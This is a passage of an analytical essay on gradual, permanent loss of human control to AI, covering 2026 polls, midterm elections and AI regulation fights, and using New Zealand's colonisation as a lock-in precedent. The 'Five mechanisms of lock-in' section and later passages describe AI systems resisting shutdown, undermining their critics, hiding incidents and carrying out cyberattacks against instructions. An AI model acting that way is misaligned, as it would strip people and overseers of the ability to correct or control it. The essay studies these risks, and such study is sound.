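In the same poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, a concern close to value erosion. This is the vague public unease that Christiano predicted. Fewer saw a high risk of greater inequality (54 per cent) or human extinction (33 per cent). Even more people worried about concrete harms such as AI hacking secure systems (73 per cent) and many jobs disappearing (65 per cent).

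A figure quoted in debates about AI campaigning suggests that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, which seems to conflict with the rising American demand for rules. It comes from the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed over 10,000 people in five countries. Such a large drop so quickly could easily come from a change in the question or in who answered it. Without the wording of both surveys, the figure is weak evidence that people have grown complacent.

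### Data centres on the ballot

Elections are a better test of support for regulation than polls, because telling a pollster that you want more regulation commits you to nothing. In the American midterms of November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters backed local limits on data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts 40 successes out of 41 ballot measures, including an outright ban on building data centres in Ohio.

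Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. But the economy, high petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy worried voters more. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republicans.

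In the survey reported in Talking Points Memo, respondents explained their opposition to data centres in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced by AI. That may be true of some voters, but far more talked about water and noise.

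Banning data centres in one place looks like the badly aimed push for reform that Christiano described, since a ban doesn't change how a company trains its models, and the company can build elsewhere. Still, AI companies need data centres, so opponents who block enough of them could gain some bargaining power over other issues.

Competition between states also proved weaker than Christiano's argument would suggest. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, although the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Abbott then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. Fear of falling behind did not stop either candidate from promising to slow down. A harder test will be whether Texas keeps the promise once investment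 starts going elsewhere.

### What campaign money bought

Two well-funded political groups fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Leading the Future, backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors, wants light federal rules. Public First, which has money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these totals:

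| Group | Spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the spending of AI and cryptocurrency groups and found that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side, and much of this was cryptocurrency money.

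*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how technology donors gave largely to Republicans. Because 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans, many of the candidates these donors backed might have lost anyway, so their defeats do not necessarily show that voters punished the AI industry.

Winning a race didn't always help Leading the Future either. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, and he lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat mobilised safety advocates, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after his employees protested. The group also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state regulation that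 its funders opposed.

The split between the two groups complicates the claim that companies that profit from AI will resist rules. Anthropic sells AI too, and some industry leaders have called for steps to slow the technology down. A large company may support rules because it fears what would happen without them, or because smaller rivals would find them harder to follow. Politicians currently hear from AI-funded groups on both sides.

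### Why public support has produced so little federal law

A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law in December 2026.

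The Trump administration has mostly tried to restrain state regulation of AI. In December 2025 an executive order created a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. In September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves.

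The industry has also had clear defeats. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a revised outline that would let stricter state laws survive. In a bipartisan statement, the governors also asked Congress to preserve the states' authority (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

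The trade association's economic case resembles the rentier argument on a small scale. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The revenue estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. A government short of money has some reason to take this case seriously, and it would have more if AI supplied most of its income.

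Opponents of regulation also have an advantage because stopping a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the president can veto any bill that passes. The industry can lose most of its competitive races and still block a federal law for years. Several incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

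Governments were ignoring majorities long before AI. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 policy proposals from 1981 to 2002 with opinion polls and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on what the United States adopted, while the wealthy and organised business groups had substantial influence. Later researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agree on about nine proposals in ten, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. But when industry and the public disagree, a poll showing 66 per cent support is a poor guide to what Congress will do.

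The European Union passed its AI Act earlier. The act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, but lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down other important provisions.

Most of these laws and proposals deal with identifiable events, such as a dangerous failure or harm to a child. A duty to report incidents can't reveal a loss of influence that happens without any incident. The revised FRONTIER Act comes closer to revealing such a loss, because it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Auditors could at least record how much of that work people still direct.

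### Pressure without abundance

The 2026 record can't show how people would respond to AI-driven abundance, because few have experienced any. In the poll covered by The Pulse of NH, only 3 per cent of people said AI was extremely good for them personally, and voters were worried about high prices. Their demand for regulation came partly from fear of losing their jobs and partly from visible incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution links the growing debate to disclosures by AI companies that their agents had carried out cyberattacks, apparently against human instructions. If companies prevent such incidents, or AI systems get better at hiding them, some of the pressure to regulate could disappear while slower problems continue.

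National wealth can also grow for decades without reaching most people. Irwin and colleagues describe the period from about 1790 to 1830 in Britain, when output per worker rose quickly but wages stagnated. Workers were discontented, and some smashed the new machines. Parliament responded in 1812 by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and most workers could not vote. A similar period with AI would anger many people, and the outcome would depend on whether they still had any power.

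Governments might instead share the gains. In June 2026 both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public should own stakes in AI companies. Alaska has done something similar with oil. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and since 1982 has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. When politicians asked in 1999 to spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83 per cent of voters refused. Alaskans had a payment to defend, and wealth had not made them too passive to defend it. If Americans received a large AI dividend, a rule that slowed AI down could cost every voter money.

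## New Zealand's colonisation as a precedent for gradual, permanent loss of control

An existential catastrophe requires a loss that nobody can undo, but the earlier examples can all be reversed. Alaskans with a dividend to defend may be slow to change course, but they can still do so at the next vote. Police forces can correct their figures, and companies can withdraw flattering chatbots. Clarke looked for a historical case of permanent loss, an idea he took from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had studied the Spanish conquistadors' rapid takeovers. Clarke wanted a slower takeover and chose the British colonisation of New Zealand, which he thought fairly close to Part I of Christiano's story.

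### Five mechanisms of lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse, even if most of them want to. Clarke describes five mechanisms that could produce it:

- Short-term incentives push every firm and government to use AI, because any that refuses loses ground to its rivals. All of them might prefer a world with less AI, but none can get there alone.
- Regulatory capture keeps rules away. People who profit from the systems pay to protect them, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million on lobbying the American government.
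- Genuine ambiguity divides the critics. Every indicator that the AI systems optimise looks good, while people who think something is wrong have no figures of their own.
- Dependency and deskilling make it too costly to stop. If AI systems do most medical and legal work, most medical and law schools will close, and few people will be able to take the work back.
- Opposition to reversal comes from the AI systems themselves. Switching a system off usually means a worse score on its objective, so the objective favours preventing that.

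Incentives, capture and ambiguity mainly delay a repair. In Clarke's argument, dependency and opposition make the delay permanent. Rohin Shah, commenting on the article, also expected lock-in to come mostly from those two.

Early farming shows how dependency works. Farmers outnumbered foragers and displaced them. After some generations, the farmers could not have returned to foraging, because it would not have fed so many people and they had probably lost the skills. Clarke thinks farming may have made life worse for thousands of years, though he notes that the evidence from ancient skeletons is disputed.

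More general AI systems could put up more opposition. A narrow system with a daily target can use only small tricks. A more general one, Clarke suggests, could distract its opponents with other issues, cut funding for research into AI that can pursue hard-to-measure goals, and undermine its opponents' leaders.

### How Māori lost control of New Zealand

When James Cook arrived in 1769, New Zealand's only inhabitants were perhaps 100,000 Māori. European traders later brought muskets, and northern tribes used them to raid tribes that had none. These Musket Wars had killed perhaps 20,000 people by about 1840. A tribe had to trade for guns to survive, whatever it thought of the traders. This pressure to trade is Clarke's clearest example of short-term incentives.

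His example of ambiguity is the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. About 540 chiefs signed it, nearly all of them in a Māori translation. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, whereas the Māori text gave it *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and promised the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, full authority over their lands. Only about 2,000 settlers lived in New Zealand then, so chiefs could reasonably expect to stay in charge. Trade was also making many Māori richer. In the early 1850s their farms supplied much of Auckland's food, and they owned flour mills and trading ships.

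The treaty also gave the Crown the first right to buy Māori land, and officials used it to stop Māori selling to anyone else. With no competing buyers, the Crown could pay very little. In 1848 Henry Kemp, a government agent, paid the Ngāi Tahu tribe £2,000 for a large part of the South Island. Clarke puts the area at over 30 per cent of New Zealand, which matches an estimate of 20 million acres. Another common estimate is 13.5 million acres, or about 20 per cent, which works out at about 28 acres per penny.

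By the late 1850s many Māori could foresee losing control. In 1858 several tribes chose a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, partly to stop land sales. They cooperated well enough to alarm the government, even though short-term incentives are supposed to prevent this kind of cooperation. In July 1863 the government sent troops into the Waikato, the king's heartland. An act passed that year let it confiscate land from "rebels". It took roughly three million acres, some from people who had not fought, and later returned or paid for part of the land.

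Māori continued to lose land after the fighting ended in 1872. The Native Land Court, which Parliament created in 1865, replaced tribal ownership with titles that at first named no more than ten owners. These owners could sell land that hundreds of their relatives used. Proving ownership required surveys and hearings so expensive that some owners had to sell land to pay for them.

Widely quoted estimates by historians and demographers show the scale of the change:

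| Date | Māori | Settlers | Land in Māori ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 70,000–90,000 | 2,000 | 66 million acres |
| 1858–60 | 56,000 | 59,000 | 21 million acres |
| 1891 | 42,000 | 627,000 | 11 million acres |

Clarke applies only the mechanisms of incentives, ambiguity and opposition to New Zealand, but regulatory capture fits too. Voters had to hold property individually, which excluded most Māori men because they held land in common. Frederick Whitaker and Thomas Russell, who led the colonial government's war effort in the Waikato, were law partners and land speculators. Dependency, one of the two mechanisms that Shah considered most important, fits less well. Tribes needed a steady supply of gunpowder, but they went on feeding and governing themselves.

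### Where the comparison breaks down

Disease killed more Māori than the wars with the British did, and settlers outnumbered Māori within twenty years of the treaty. Neither process has a clear counterpart in the erosion of values through proxy measures, nor does the British invasion of the Waikato. The British knowingly sought land, and nobody in New Zealand set out to improve Māori welfare and then mistook some measure for it. The case can therefore show only what may happen once one party has become much stronger and wants something different, not how a proxy drifts away from its underlying good in the first place.

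Māori also saw the danger, whereas Christiano imagines a decline in which people never agree on when to raise the alarm. Hōne Heke, a chief who had signed the treaty, became disillusioned, and he and his allies cut down the British flagstaff at Kororāreka four times in 1844 and 1845. The king's followers fought in the 1860s, and the people of Parihaka peacefully protested by pulling up surveyors' pegs and ploughing confiscated land until troops occupied their village in 1881. New Zealand is therefore a poor model of an unnoticed loss, but it is still discouraging because Māori recognised the threat, organised against it and lost anyway.

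Some of the loss has since been reversed. Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 and in 1985 allowed it to hear claims going back to 1840. Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu, two of the largest tribal groups, reached settlements in the 1990s worth NZ$170 million each, with apologies from the Crown. The money was a small fraction of what they had lost, and Māori have not regained control of the country. Still, they recovered influence that an observer in 1872 might have thought gone for good. They managed this because they had survived, could vote, held a signed treaty and could appeal to the sense of justice of the settlers' descendants. Such an appeal would work on AI systems only if they cared about justice too.

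Clarke chose New Zealand because it fitted, and he recommended looking for cases where the mechanisms had failed to cause lock-in. Japan is a good candidate. Foreign warships forced it into unequal treaties in the 1850s, but it reorganised its government, bought and built modern weapons, and had regained full control of its tariffs by 1911. It had about 30 million people and few foreign settlers, and it soon had a single government that could act for the whole country. So adopting a dangerous technology under pressure doesn't always end in lost control, though a divided population is in a much worse position.

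### Gradual disempowerment

British power came to New Zealand from outside, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that could come from ordinary decisions to use AI. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting, and also simply by being needed. If AI makes people unnecessary, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system disobeys anyone.

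In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Firms sell people coffee because people have wages to spend on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises output from 100 to 2,000 while people's spending doubles from 70 to 140. People are twice as rich, but their spending has fallen from 70 per cent of output to 7 per cent, so most output is now produced for someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

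Culture has also needed people to carry it, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear along with their community, which limited the harm it could do. This limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems write, select and pass on to each other. One early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

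The paper compares the possible future of human culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways flourishing more than ever but who have little influence over the states around them. Their situation resembles that of Māori more closely than anything in Christiano's post does.

Governments, finally, need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and AI could make them less dependent on all three than oil states are.

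Kulveit and colleagues argue that repairing the economy, the state or culture can weaken another of the three. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. If the state regulates culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they know. Giving voters more power to restrain the state also gives more power to whoever shapes the voters' opinions. Companies can use their profits to influence both law and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

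Unlike Christiano's argument, this one doesn't assume that intent alignment fails. Each AI system may do what its operator wants, but operators under competitive pressure may want fewer people involved, in which case solving intent alignment would not be enough to prevent a loss of control.

These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems. They also need to explain why the humans who own AI companies would lose control. If a few owners kept control, most people would be powerless, but humans would still be directing events. They argue that owners who insist on close oversight will lose to those who delegate. This is convincing for decisions about prices and suppliers, but less so for decisions about a company's purpose.

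A 2026 criticism disputes the starting claim that these systems now serve people fairly well. On this view, the public is getting worse at understanding what is happening and institutions have stopped correcting their mistakes, so two conditions for a rapid loss of control already exist. People would then hand over decisions to AI sooner and find it harder to take them back. Between 2017 and 2023, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 to 28 per cent. The education researcher Thomas Kane says that pupils' progress began to decline before the pandemic, after politicians weakened the test-score system that had served as an early warning. If he is right, giving up a flawed proxy measure can also hide a decline.

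The third piece of evidence is Gilens and Page's finding that average citizens had little independent influence on American policy. But their data begin in 1981, so they show that this influence was weak, not that it had declined, and a reading test is weak evidence of whether a country can regulate AI. The criticism gives good reason to doubt that societies start out healthy, but much less reason to think they are already beyond repair.

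### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a risk that also builds up slowly but ends in collapse. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), she expects many smaller harms to wear down a society's resilience until it can no longer absorb a shock. Her "perfect storm" combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. In an invented example, a country faces three problems at once, any one of which it could have survived alone: a cyberattack cuts off the power in several cities, people no longer believe official warnings, and the government has already spent its reserves on the unemployed.

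Under gradual disempowerment, by contrast, institutions may run better than ever while needing people less and less. Record growth and a shrinking human share of the economy would therefore be warning signs of Kulveit's scenario, while blackouts and bank failures would be warning signs of Kasirzadeh's. The collapse she describes would be hard to miss and might destroy the data centres that AI runs on. Survivors could then have a chance to rebuild, so her account needs a further argument for why the damage would be irreversible.

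### How long a gradual phase could last

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to improve alignment and repair the damage, or lose nearly everything. He described only one lasting mixture of these outcomes, a geographical split in which AI systems, including robot armies, might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control.

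Christiano conceded much of this. He had estimated about a year before an open takeover because he expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before extremely rapid technological change. He accepted that Part I was misleading in this respect, especially its last sentence, about humanity spreading through the stars. He wrote that if there is a vast structure around the sun by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048.

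He still thought the gradual phase deserved attention, because it is the last chance to prevent the disaster. He also expected it to look harmless. Developers could probably train AI systems not to kill people by rewarding actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the real problem would involve facts too complicated for anyone to follow. Even Māori had much longer to respond, since 23 years passed between the treaty and the invasion of the Waikato.

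A commenter called SoerenMind questioned Shulman's hopeful case, arguing that fairly well-aligned AI may pursue slightly the wrong goal when people ask it to improve alignment, as it does on other tasks. Its help would be safe if people could check the results, but then they could probably have supervised AI without much trouble anyway. The measurability gap applies here too, because people can tell fairly easily whether a feed shows less clickbait, but not whether a new training method has made an AI system trustworthy.

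Shulman's argument also works better against some harms than others. Most people would gladly use AI to undo manipulation that nobody wanted. But if the cause is competition, as Kulveit and colleagues believe, each firm and government may use its well-aligned AI to compete harder. They would have to agree to stop, and AI might help with that only if somebody wanted an agreement. Shulman is probably right that a world only partly under human control would not last for centuries, but he gives less reason to think that people would end up in control.

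### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In his view, they leave out feedback that counteracts it, such as strikes, protests and new laws, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. His examples of opposition include the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent disputes such as the Hollywood writers' 2023 campaign for rules on AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

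Jedlička expects the conflict to grow. People whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who have lost jobs or independence could form an opposing movement. Europe, China and the United States have different institutions and would probably adopt AI at different speeds, so disempowerment need not be global. Fear of very advanced AI could also change how it develops before it exists. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of such AI. A warning about disempowerment could then prove false because people believed it. American voters took a small step of this kind in 2026 when they restricted data centres, though most of them were worried about water, noise and bills.

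The criticism that gradual scenarios count only harmful feedback is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether the state, the economy and culture could restrain each other, and whether citizens could revolt. They conclude that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. But Jedlička is right that they say little about a society that resists before any government has such powers.

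New Zealand's history supports Jedlička's view that conflict is likely, but gives little reason to expect that conflict would prevent a permanent loss of control. After the invasion, the king's followers withdrew to a region that they kept largely closed to settlers until the early 1880s, but they couldn't prevent the wider loss. Jedlička says that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Conflict could even speed up the process if governments responded by automating their armies. His critique shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, but a violent decline could also end in a permanent loss of control.

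### What permanence requires

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Depending on AI, or delegating decisions to it for a time, is not enough. People keep meaningful influence as long as their institutions can challenge decisions and change what AI systems are for, even if nobody supervises each action.

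They distinguish how much influence people have now from the chance that they will avoid losing it permanently. In 1872 Māori had little influence over the colony's government, but the later settlements showed that the loss was not total or entirely permanent. Failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, so anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain what rules out each remaining way to recover. Clarke attempts such an explanation with dependency and opposition, as does Christiano with his later view that power-seeking AI is the main cause of lock-in.

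Sienicki and Sienicki also show how a risk estimate can leave out gradual loss altogether. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q the chance of avoiding every existential outcome if C happens. The total risk is

P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 10 per cent chance of happening and Q is 80 per cent. The risk from catastrophes is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people lose control permanently without any catastrophe, the total is 5 per cent, and an analyst who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of it. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes belongs in the first part of the formula, and the quiet displacement Kulveit describes belongs in the second. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

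### How bad the end state would be

Even a permanent loss of control might not be a catastrophe by everyone's standards. How one judges Clarke's four possible worlds depends on whether one considers the lives people lead in them or everything humanity could have achieved.

| Clarke's possible world | Judged by people's lives | Judged by humanity's potential |
|---|---|---|
| Humans grow powerless and slowly die out | Much worse than today | Catastrophe |
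| Healthy people spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds | Worse, unless comfort matters more than freedom | Probably a catastrophe |
| People live better than today but use only one per cent of the reachable universe | Better than today | Catastrophe if value grows in step with resources |
| People live much better, helped by proxies they have improved over time | Much better than today | A loss, perhaps not a catastrophe |

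The third of these worlds is the most divisive, perhaps even among those who care about the distant future. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, people who get only one per cent of them, or 200 million, lose 99 per cent of the possible value. But if one galaxy counts as zero and each tenfold increase adds one unit of value, 200 million galaxies are worth 8.3 units and 20 billion are worth 10.3, so people keep about 80 per cent.

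The verdict also depends on what happens to the other 99 per cent. Eli Tyre, commenting on *What failure looks like*, thought it mattered a great deal whether the AI systems were suffering or enjoying themselves. If they had good lives, someone who values every mind equally might not think the resources wasted. If they had no experiences, or terrible ones, the loss would be at least as large as it looks.

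Kulveit and colleagues take the stricter view that losing control over resources would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's life got worse. New Zealand's history gives some support to the idea that better living conditions don't necessarily compensate for such a loss. Māori today live far longer than their ancestors did in 1769, but few people would say that this makes up for the land confiscations.

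Someone who cares only about people alive today or soon to be born still has a reason to worry about the third world, because it may not last. Its inhabitants are well off as long as whoever controls the other 99 per cent leaves them alone, and they have no way to enforce that. The Māori farmers who supplied Auckland in the early 1850s were also prosperous, but within about ten years the colonial government had invaded the Waikato and confiscated much of their land.
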